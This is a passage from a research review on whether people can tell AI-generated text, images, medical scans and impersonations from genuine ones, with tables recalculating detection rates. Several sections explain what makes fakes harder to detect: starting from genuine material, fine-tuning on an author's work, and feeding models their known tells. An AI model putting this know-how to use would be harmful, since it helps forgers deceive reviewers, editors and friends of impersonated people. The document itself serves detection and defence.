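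That figure looks close to the results for English articles, but most of the examples were pairs of one human and one AI text, and the annotators only had to pick the human one. Under signal detection theory, 87.6% on pairs corresponds to about 79% on single texts for someone with no bias toward either answer. In the only two tests that used single texts with a yes-or-no answer, one person scored 50.1% on Arabic tweets and another scored 80% on Russian academic summaries. Still, three annotators averaged 97% on Chinese student essays in a harder format, where a pair could contain one human text, two or none.

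Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. It was almost perfect for some news articles and for answers on a Chinese question-and-answer site, but 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang, Xing and colleagues suggest that language models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data includes so much of it. Since they tested no laypeople, their study can't show how much of the accuracy was due to expertise. Many of the scores came from one annotator each. The only English score, 99.8%, came from one undergraduate who compared peer reviews.

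Familiarity with generators has so far been less useful for detecting fake images. It made no difference to the radiologists. Before training, intelligence analysts who rarely used generative AI scored 68.4% and frequent users scored 72.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. This may be because people who edit AI text have to read it line by line, while someone who generates a picture can glance at it and move on. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, warns in the university's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) that experience can even mislead, because the examples people know from popular tools don't reflect how realistic the most advanced face generators have become.

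### The signs that good and poor readers use

People who detect AI text well interpret some of its features in the opposite way from other readers, rather than just paying more attention. In the study by Russell and colleagues, unsuccessful readers took any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, while successful ones knew the particular words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The human articles contained more small errors than the AI ones, but unsuccessful readers expected humans to write more grammatically. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook many ordinary news articles for AI text.

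The successful readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations and sentence structure in 35.9%, including a habit of listing things in threes. They also noticed that quotations from different experts sounded alike, and that human journalists repeated "says" where AI tended to use "notes" or "explains". Some signs were obvious to only one reader, such as the recurring names Emily and Sarah. Between 60% and 70% of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included someone with one of those names.

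None of these signs proves that an article is AI-generated. Journalists also write "crucial", and the successful readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for wrongly rejecting a genuine article. The only AI article that fooled the majority did so because three readers who relied mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few signs of AI in either.

Some signs of AI text depend less on fashions in wording. Across nine languages, Wang, Xing and colleagues found that human texts were more concrete, with exact figures, dates, and names of people and places, while AI texts were more general. Human texts also varied more in length, structure and mood, and reflected local culture and religion better. A reviewer who knows the field could help, since a reviewer has to know a place to notice that an essay lacks a detail any local would include.

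An employer can use the reasons reviewers give for their verdicts to find out which rules the reviewers follow and whether those rules still work. Giving reasons doesn't make a verdict more likely to be correct. Participants in the *TURING* experiment could name reasons, and this hardly affected their accuracy.

### Talent for faces

An employer choosing people to review portraits might look for natural ability. Super-recognisers are exceptionally good at recognising human faces, and some police forces and researchers treat them as specialists. *Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 of them with 89 motivated volunteers. Each participant judged 200 faces, half of them real photographs and half AI-generated faces that matched the real ones in gender, posture and expression (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). The researchers had removed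 images with obvious flaws.

Super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the volunteers 50.7%. For someone with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", 57.3% corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4. That is a small advantage for people with such a rare talent, and some volunteers did better than some super-recognisers.

Super-recognisers did, however, use a cue that worked. AI-generated faces tend to be unusually average, with symmetrical features and typical proportions. Dunn and colleagues confirmed this with neural networks trained to recognise faces, which place similar faces close together on a kind of map. AI faces were nearer the centre of the map than real ones, and super-recognisers were more likely to call those central faces artificial. The volunteers did not use this cue. According to Dolan, they paid attention to age and often assumed that older-looking faces were real.

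Super-recognisers were also more often right when they felt sure, while the volunteers' confidence had no relation to their accuracy. If this holds in other tests, a super-recogniser's doubt would be a useful reason to send a portrait for further checks, even though super-recognisers are often wrong.

This talent may not extend beyond faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* examines whether people have a general ability to tell real from synthetic, and its title indicates that they do not, at least across faces and voices. An employer who needs someone to check recorded calls should therefore test candidates on recordings. For any medium, testing candidates on the relevant kind of fake gives better evidence than testing them for a related talent.

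### What short training can do

A few minutes of instruction can help people find visible flaws. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues tested a training session that took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces with text that pointed out a fault in each, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, learned after each whether they had been right, and looked at the examples again.

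Without training, super-recognisers performed at about chance and ordinary participants performed below it. Trained participants in both groups did significantly better, by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws, because otherwise they would have gained less from the training. Super-recognisers used averageness in the study by Dunn and colleagues, which fits that explanation.

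ANU concludes, more pessimistically, that people cannot easily learn to spot AI faces. The two results are compatible because Gray and colleagues taught people to look for flaws, while Dunn and colleagues removed images with obvious flaws before their test. A forger can also discard flawed images, so five minutes of training on flaws such as crooked teeth is likely to help mostly against careless fakes.

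Training can also make people too suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Chen and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it by 5 points on real ones. They also cite an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which written checklists without pictures produced no significant improvement.

The 32 analysts trained for half an hour. An expert showed them 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and explained five kinds of fault: impossible anatomy, an artificial style, objects that could not work, wrong light or perspective, and scenes that made no historical or cultural sense. The real photographs had blemishes, such as compression marks, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as proof of AI. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 others after it, about half of them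 AI-generated.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points, from 72%, and that most of this came from a 14-point improvement on real photographs. If so, the training would have avoided the usual problem of making people distrust genuine images. Judging by their own table, though, the gain was smaller and came mainly from catching more fakes.

The researchers divided the images into two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged set A before training and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The published effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Since both groups had the same training, that difference measures how much easier one set was than the other. Averaging the two improvements would cancel out the difference in difficulty between the sets and give an estimate of the change after training.

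| Images | Change, group that ended with set A | Change, group that ended with set B | Difference (the published effect) | Average (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10 points | +1 point | 9 points | +5.5 points |
| Real photographs | +10 points | −4 points | 14 points | +3 points |
| AI-generated | +10 points | +6 points | 4 points | +8 points |

The two published figures for portraits can't both be right. Analysts judged 69.3% of portraits correctly before training, so the reported gain of 39.8 points would take them to 109%.

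The signal detection results in the same paper agree with the averages. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, a statistically significant gain, while the criterion moved slightly towards "AI-generated". If the analysts had improved mainly by accepting more real photographs, the criterion would have moved the other way. They therefore got better at telling real photographs from AI-generated ones, by a useful amount for half an hour's work, without rejecting more real photographs.

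Even the smaller gain may come partly from practice, because no analyst judged a second round of images without the training. Analysts without forensic experience gained about 9 points, and those with more than a year of it gained about 2. Beginners may benefit most, but the groups were small, and people who start with a low score also tend to improve by chance.

The analysts' comments did become more specific. Before the session, they tended to write comments like "fingers" or "something looks off". Afterwards, they mentioned floating chairs and doors that opened onto nothing. They cited anatomy, which had been their most common reason, less often, and objects and style somewhat more often. Looking for a wider range of signs should help as generators get better at hands.

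### How long the gains last

People may forget what they learned, and generators may stop making the mistakes that people learned to spot. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues tested the analysts only immediately after the session, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The researchers mention that Facebook ran a campaign with tips on false news, and that its benefit in the United States did not last. That campaign was about news, not AI images, but it suggests that one session may not be enough.

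Changes in generators may be the greater problem. The analysts trained and tested on pictures from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly. ANU lists distorted teeth, badly attached ears and glasses that merged with the skin as faults that once gave away fake faces but are now much rarer. Annotator 3's detection rate for fakes fell from 93.3% to 16.7% when the researchers switched to a new model.

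Any sign that can be taught in a training course can also go into a prompt. Wang, Xing and colleagues told language models how their writing differed from human writing, and this closed the gap fully or partly in over half the cases. Cultural detail and variety were harder to fix. When Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro their readers' guidebook, the share of correct explanations that mentioned vocabulary fell from 57.1% to 42.3%. Four of the five readers still caught at least 86.7% of the articles because they could use other signs.

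Reviewers who know many signs are therefore likely to stay useful for longer than those who rely on one. No study here gives a safe interval between training sessions, but an employer can find one by testing its reviewers. The screening that Russell and colleagues used, with a few difficult items followed by a larger mixed batch, would work as a regular check if the fakes came from current generators and the genuine items were new to the reviewers. The check should record hit rates and false alarm rates separately for each reviewer and each generator. Annotator 3's average over all five batches looks respectable, with 59.3% of the fakes caught and only 2% of the genuine articles rejected, but this reviewer caught none of the fakes from the newest model.

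## What changes when a fake is made from genuine material

Reviewers learn to look for signs left by the generator, such as a tooth in the wrong place or a word that language models overuse. These signs can appear only in the parts of a fake that the generator invented. When some of the content comes from genuine material instead, reviewers have fewer places to find them.

When a model makes a chest X-ray from a description alone, anything in the picture can go wrong. Wang and colleagues mention implausible anatomy, overly smooth texture and inconsistent greys. Starting from a real X-ray is closer to editing. The model can follow the original for everything except the disease, so the ribs a radiologist checks are largely those of a real person. A genuine template should similarly help someone fake a receipt or an identity card, which a later section covers.

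With text, a model that imitates a novelist without copying can't keep most of the original, so it must generate every word of the new page. If the prompt includes the novelist's pages as examples, the model will imitate them but keep much of its usual style. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the novelist's books, can change that usual style. The two methods have given very different results.

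### Chest X-rays with and without a real image

The study by Wang and colleagues is the most direct test of matching, because the same radiologists judged fakes made from the same findings with and without a real X-ray. The researchers took 320 X-rays of patients, 80 for each of four conditions: an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, and pneumonia. Two image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, each made two fakes for every patient, one from the written findings alone and one from the findings plus another person's normal X-ray. The researchers shuffled the resulting 1,280 fakes with the 320 real X-rays.

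Four radiologists saw the images one at a time, along with the patient's age, sex, disease and main finding, and answered "AI-generated" or "real". They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of the real X-rays AI-generated. Since all the images were in one shuffled set, the radiologists could not apply a stricter standard to one kind of fake, so this 7.6% false alarm rate applies to both. Discriminability (d′) therefore falls from about 1.6 for fakes made from text alone to about 1.0 for those made from a real X-ray. Someone who favours neither answer would be right 79% of the time with the first kind and 69% with the second.

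| Image model | What the model received | Fakes called fake | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Findings only | 63.5% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI | Findings only | 48.7% | 1.4 |
| Google | Findings and a real X-ray | 37.8% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | Findings and a real X-ray | 30.2% | 0.9 |

OpenAI's model made more convincing fakes than Google's, both with and without a real X-ray to work from. But Google's model with a real X-ray fooled the radiologists more often than OpenAI's without one, and the gap between the two models shrank from about 15 percentage points to about 8 when both had one. Genuine material can make up for a weaker generator, perhaps because it supplies the parts that the generator gets wrong.

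The models also changed the rest of the original X-rays. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means that two images are identical, the fakes scored an average of 0.68 against their originals for OpenAI's model and 0.61 for Google's, which suggests that both models redrew much of the picture. OpenAI's model stayed closer to the original, and its fakes were harder to catch. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's fakes were also harder to catch when the model had no original to follow.

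Among the matched fakes, the radiologists most often detected those showing a collapsed lung, catching 40.3% of OpenAI's and 43.1% of Google's. A collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as a fine line with a change of texture beside it. A normal X-ray has no such line, so the model has to create it. Wang and colleagues suggest that these details are still difficult for models to generate, though they did not record what the radiologists were looking at when deciding.

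Matching also made the radiologists agree less about which images were fake, so whether a matched fake was detected depended a good deal on who reviewed it. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.31 for fakes made from text alone and 0.13 for matched fakes.

The radiologists differed just as widely in how many matched fakes they caught. In a later stage of the study, covered in the section on genuine specimens, each looked again at the ones they had missed. Judging by the numbers missed, the four had caught about 51%, 43%, 30% and 12% of the matched fakes. The least experienced radiologist, with four years in practice, caught the fewest, but the one with 13 years caught the most, ahead of the one with 20. Without each radiologist's false alarm rate, nobody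 can tell whether the one who caught 12% was worse at seeing the difference or more willing to accept an image as real.

Because 80% of the images in this test were fake, the 34.0% figure is a poor forecast for a hospital or an insurer. The comparison between the two methods is still valid, since both kinds of fake were in the same mix. The radiologists also saw cropped copies in an ordinary image format, and the full files that hospitals use might have held more clues.

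### Altered research figures and synthetic brain scans

A fake can stay even closer to its source if the forger changes a genuine item instead of borrowing from someone else's. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested this with two kinds of picture that biomedical papers use as evidence. The first was western blots, whose dark bands show how much of a protein each sample contains. The second was photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals, in which tumour size shows whether a treatment worked.

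The researchers took 52 such images from 16 published studies and had ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI's image generator, make an altered version of each. Each new version looked like the original but reversed the result, so that a protein that had increased now seemed to have decreased. Most images took several attempts, and the researchers discarded the failures.

The reviewers were 24 researchers with PhD-level training and more than five years of experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. All were active peer reviewers who knew these kinds of image well. Their average accuracy was 50.5%. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake and the same share of the genuine ones, so a verdict of "fake" was no evidence that an image had been altered (d′ = 0).

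The share of fakes that reviewers caught varied widely from person to person (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points), as did the share of genuine images they accepted (18 points), but their overall accuracy varied much less (7 points). This means that reviewers who caught more fakes also tended to reject more genuine images, so they differed mostly in how suspicious they were and very little in skill.

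Two of the three commercial detection programs that Luo and colleagues tried did better. The best one rated an altered image as more suspicious than a genuine one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The third program was no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues consider even the best program too weak to rely on alone, partly because a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary investigation.

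They advise peer reviewers to spend less time on digital flaws and more on biology, such as protein bands at the wrong molecular weight or tumours that grew at an implausible rate. This makes sense because the model changed the part of the image that shows the result. However, the experiment didn't test whether reviewers who follow this advice catch more fakes.

In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), Wu, Yao and colleagues made synthetic images for a medical purpose, not to deceive anyone. Surgeons who remove tumours of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, want to know beforehand whether the tumour is soft or fibrous. A specialised type of MRI scan helps predict this, but it takes longer and is more complicated to carry out than a standard scan. The researchers trained a network to convert a standard scan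 into images of the specialised type, so each synthetic image came from a real scan of the same patient's head.

Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of MRI experience, each judged 150 images, half of them synthetic. Their accuracy was 48.7% and 52.0%. Together they labelled 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic, so they mostly answered "real" and could barely tell the two apart, if at all. Unlike the radiologists with the matched X-rays, they agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to have reacted to the same features, which were about as common in real scans as in synthetic ones.

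| Fakes | Genuine material the model started from | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | None | 56.1% | 7.6% | 1.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Another person's X-ray | 34.0% | 7.6% | 1.0 |
| Research figures | The figure itself | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Brain scans | Another scan of the same patient | 19.3% | 16.7% | 0.1 |

The table is consistent with d′ falling to zero as the source material gets closer to the fake, but only the two chest X-ray rows come from an experiment that changed nothing else. Luo and colleagues kept only their successes, while Wang and colleagues showed the radiologists everything the models produced. The network that made the brain scans did only one job, and the researchers trained it on scans from patients with the same kind of tumour. Neither study included fakes made without genuine material, so neither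 can show how much of the difficulty came from matching. The best estimate of the effect of matching alone is the fall of about 0.6 in d′ for the X-rays, which comes from four radiologists using one hospital's screens.

### Imitations of well-known authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the fullest comparison for text. The researchers chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. For each author, three of these writers produced a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the content required.

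The researchers gave three 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions and samples, using in-context prompting, in which models see the samples only as part of their input. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage the model would have to imitate. They also checked that the generated passages did not repeat the books word for word.

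The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each saw a human imitation next to an AI one and chose the better written. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. Nobody told them which imitation came from a machine.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. The results are easier to compare as percentages. An odds ratio of 8.16, for example, means that trained writers chose the AI passage 74% of the time.

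| Judges and question | Chose the AI passage, prompted models (calculated) | Chose the AI passage, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted imitations and preferred the fine-tuned ones. General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted and human imitations, but slightly preferred the prompted ones as writing. The fine-tuned model won on style for 29 of the 30 authors. How much an author had published made almost no difference, so having published little does not do much to protect an author from imitation.

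Results from detection software changed even more sharply. A program called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Another, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither program flagged any of the human passages in this test.

Among the prompted passages, the trained writers liked a passage less the more strongly Pangram rated it as AI-generated, which suggests that the writers and the software were responding to some of the same features. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, leaving most of it unexplained. After fine-tuning, their share dropped to about 1%, which was not distinguishable from zero. This drop indicates that fine-tuning removes some of the model's habits rather than merely hiding them.

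### Preferring a text and detecting it

None of these readers had to say where a passage came from. The experiment therefore gives no hit rate or false alarm rate for human readers, and a preference for AI writing doesn't show that people can't recognise it.

A strong preference suggests that readers could see a difference. Suppose the trained writers had known that a machine wrote one passage in each pair. If they had assumed the closer imitation was the machine's, they would have picked out the machine's passage in 74% of the fine-tuned pairs, compared with only 26% if they had credited the closer imitation to the human. The lower score is quite possible, since readers of short stories have been known to credit the better text to a human, but it would come from using the wrong rule rather than from being unable to tell the passages apart.

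Both passages in each pair were also imitations, one by an AI and one by a student. A forger would claim that the AI passage was by Margaret Atwood herself, and a reviewer would have to tell it from her own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that they never compared the AI passages with the originals because readers could have found the originals online or remembered them, and would then have chosen them for that reason.

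Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper covers the same 28 writers and the same experiment, with 131 general readers, so it isn't independent confirmation. It counts majority votes instead of individual choices and finds the same reversal. On quality, the trained writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI passage in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. The trained writers' votes on style don't support the word "indistinguishable", since they chose the fine-tuned passage in 81.1% of pairs.

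The interviews in the same paper bear more directly on detection. Some weeks after the experiment, 21 of the writers learned which passages were AI-generated. One had thought she was better at recognising AI writing, and another had always believed people could sense something human in a text. These writers had evidently not noticed that they were reading AI writing. However, no one had asked them to look for it, and the researchers had chosen the passages for discussion from pairs in which the AI passage had won. The interviews show that skilled readers can admire AI writing without suspecting its origin, but not how often the same readers would detect it if they tried.

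The software verdicts are the only direct evidence on detection in this experiment. A program that was nearly perfect at detecting prompted text was almost useless on text from the fine-tuned model.

### Imitations judged by people who know the person

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell someone they knew from a model posing as that person. The 114 participants had three-minute text chats. After each chat, they said whether they had been talking to the person or the model, and they learned the answer before the next one. Twelve people let the experiment use their identities and old messages.

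Some of the models had a sample of the person's chats in their prompt. Others were versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fine-tuned on the person's messages. All the models in the table could also look up facts about the person's life.

| Chat partner | Judged to be the real person | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% | 1.2 |
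| o1, prompted | 12.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned model fooled people nearly twice as often as the best prompted model, although it was much smaller and less capable in general. Most of its success came from style. It still passed in 42.1% of chats without the facts about the person's life, and the difference from its rate with those facts is small enough to be chance.

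Participants also mistook the real person for a machine in nearly three chats out of ten. Around 72% of the chats were with a model, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. They would probably trust an unexpected message from a friend more readily.

The prompted models wrote messages that were too polished and too enthusiastic, even when they included personal details. The fine-tuned models wrote more like the person but sometimes changed the subject or switched opinions without warning. Shi and colleagues suspect that the training messages caused this. Friends often change topic because something has just happened, and the model may have learned to change topic without any information about the events behind it.

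An impostor can also be detected because it exaggerates its target's style. *Who are you?* (2026) describes this happening with a system built from ten years of the lead author's digital messages. The judges had known the author for between two and 13 years. Most groups of judges relied on four kinds of clue: word choice, small habits such as those of spelling and punctuation, how conscientious the writer seemed, and how outgoing. The result may not hold for other people, since there was only one target, but it agrees with earlier work cited in the paper, in which imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. An organisation that receives a doubtful message should therefore ask a colleague of the supposed sender before it asks an expert who has never met them.

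### What a prompt alone can do

Most people who want to imitate someone will paste a few samples into a chatbot and ask for more of the same, rather than fine-tune a model. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well this works for ordinary people, using Amazon customer reviews. They gave six models three reviews by one customer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a new review in the same style about a different kind of product. They did this for 100 customers, with a short prompt and a more detailed one, and collected 2,400 generated reviews.

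Gupta and Ishihara judged the imitations using software that converts each text into a point in a space where texts by the same author tend to lie close together. They set the maximum distance that best separated pairs of reviews by the same customer from pairs by different customers, and counted an imitation as successful if it fell within that distance of the imitated customer's own reviews.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The more detailed prompt made little difference for most models.

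Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under either prompt, its reviews contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the customers' own reviews, even though the detailed prompt told it not to copy. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the customers' reviews with one another, they found only 58 exact matches. Copying is the closest text equivalent to starting from a real X-ray, because the genuine parts pass any test of style. But anyone who had the earlier reviews could use them to identify the fake.

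Most of the other models had the opposite problem. Real customers repeat their favourite phrases from one review to the next, and these models reused such phrases less than the customers did. Each model also had its own recognisable style. A simple word-counting program correctly identified the writer of a review, either a human or one of the six models, about 87% of the time.

The choice of customers made imitation easier for the models. The 100 customers had the most consistent styles out of more than 2,000, and Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were easier to imitate. Someone whose writing varies more from one message to the next should be harder to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

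These findings are compatible with the success of the fine-tuned imitations of novelists. In every study that tested both methods on the same judges, fine-tuning did much better than prompting, whether the judges were trained writers, general readers, acquaintances or detection software. Gupta and Ishihara used only prompts, with models about a year newer than those that failed to convince the trained writers. General progress had therefore not made prompting a substitute for fine-tuning by early 2026, at least for product reviews.

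The tests also measured different things. Gupta and Ishihara's software checked whether a text resembled one customer's writing, while Pangram checked whether a machine had written it. A bland review can fail the first test and still seem human to a shopper who has read nothing else by that customer. Gupta and Ishihara warn that even the weaker imitations might deceive ordinary readers, who seldom examine style closely. The finding that general readers saw no difference between prompted and human imitations gives this some support.

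For a publisher or an archive, the most important case would be a fine-tuned imitation judged by a reader who is good at recognising AI text. The five skilled readers in the study by Russell and colleagues judged only prompted articles, and their majority vote was right about all but one. They relied mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure, both of which fine-tuning changes.

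## Using a first impression, and knowing when to distrust it

Reviewers often feel that something is wrong with an item before they can identify a fault. Intelligence analysts in the study by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues sometimes wrote only that something looked off before they were trained. That feeling may come from long experience with genuine items or just from an unusual picture, and the reviewer can't easily tell which. Psychologists have worked out when experts' first impressions deserve trust, and experiments with X-rays show how much an expert can take in at a glance.

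### Recognition learned from many cases

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon had a chess master and weaker players look at a chess position for five seconds at a time and rebuild it on an empty board. According to Matuschak, in *Chase and Simon*, the better players placed more pieces after each look if the position came from a real game, but not if the pieces stood at random. A better general memory would have helped with both. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* summarises Chase and Simon's explanation that masters can't hold more units in mind than novices, but their units are larger because they remember a familiar group of pieces as one.

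Later work slightly qualifies this result. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage even with random material. Small familiar patterns occur in it by chance, and experts recognise them.

Recognition can also guide action. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders choose a plan when they have no time to compare alternatives. He and his colleagues expected them to weigh two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and then deliberately checked the plan by imagining how it would unfold. If they found a flaw, they tried to fix it, and they looked for another plan only if they couldn't. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

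Klein admired expert intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. They expected to disagree when they compared their evidence, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they mostly agreed. Both accept Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer.

People can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in intensive care who could tell that a newborn was developing a serious infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When researchers took them through particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A reviewer who can't say what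 is wrong with a document may still have noticed something real.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. First, the environment must be regular, so that certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but public information can't reliably predict a share price, because the price would already reflect it. Second, the person must have had a chance to learn the signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

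Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

A person's confidence doesn't show whether the two conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he knew each one. He learned from the training school's statistics that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if all of it is weak.

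Skill at one task can also fail to carry over to a similar one. Auditors who are expert with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, may be much worse at judging signs of fraud. The same may be true of radiologists, whose long practice in diagnosis did not make them better at recognising synthetic X-rays.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Some of the best evidence that experts' first impressions contain information comes from radiology, where researchers can check a radiologist's hunch about a mammogram (a breast X-ray) against a biopsy or the woman's later health.

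Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 breast specialists for half a second each. A white shape then covered the breast area to prevent further examination, and the specialists rated how abnormal each image had seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers use "gist" to mean the overall impression an observer forms in a fraction of a second, before searching for details.

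If we pair an image showing cancer with one from a healthy woman, the typical specialist rated the cancer image higher about 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to about 65% when the cancer image was replaced with one of the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other. It was similar for earlier mammograms that had been judged normal but on which radiologists could see signs of cancer in hindsight.

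The most surprising images were mammograms taken at a screening before the women were diagnosed, on which radiologists could find no sign of cancer even in hindsight. The typical specialist rated these images higher than those of healthy women about 55.5% of the time, and 20 of the 23 specialists scored above 50%. The effect remained after Brennan and colleagues removed the two highest-rated images. But it is small. By the usual formulas, 55.5% on pairs corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2, compared with about 1.3 for the images with cancer.

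A person can form this kind of impression without being able to locate what caused it. Brennan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which specialists classified briefly shown mammograms better than chance but did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. The specialists seem to have responded to something spread across the image, such as its texture.

People without medical training can't do this. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, tested 23 psychology students on mammograms, once with half a second per image and once with as long as they liked. The students had seen a short presentation on the signs of abnormality, but they performed at chance both times. They rated the earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer as more normal than those of healthy women, while the radiologists rated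 them as more abnormal. The students seem to have used density as a rough guide, and those earlier images happened to show less dense tissue.

The expert's advantage depends on seeing the image in its familiar form. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000, and to 18 final-year medical students. With a fifth of a second per image, the radiologists did significantly better on upright X-rays than on upside-down ones, while the students guessed on both. With half a second, the radiologists improved on the upright X-rays but not on the upside-down ones. An upside-down X-ray contains the same details, so the radiologists must have been recognising how the parts normally fit together.

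### What a longer look adds

Experts do much better when they can examine an image properly than when they rely on a first impression. Raat and colleagues cite d′ values from earlier experiments on chest X-rays and mammograms. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2021), the same 19 radiologists judged 60 cases both ways.

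| Images | d′ after a glimpse | d′ in free or usual viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, cited by Raat and colleagues | 1.0 (0.2 seconds) | 2.5 |
| Mammograms, cited by Raat and colleagues | about 1 (0.25 seconds) | 1.9 |
| Mammograms, Gandomkar and colleagues (calculated) | 1.0 (0.5 seconds) | 1.8 |

Someone who favours neither answer would be right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, about 83% with a d′ of 1.9, and about 89% with a d′ of 2.5. An expert can therefore learn a good deal from a glimpse, but would make many avoidable mistakes by stopping there.

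The improvement seems to come from searching the image, not just from seeing it for longer. Raat and colleagues gave 11 radiologists unlimited time but asked them to go by their gut feeling and not to search for abnormalities. They took about five and a half seconds per image. Compared with 16 others who had seen the images for half a second, they did better on one measure, but there was no clear difference on another. The comparison is imperfect because the groups were small and one group saw both breasts while the other saw a single breast.

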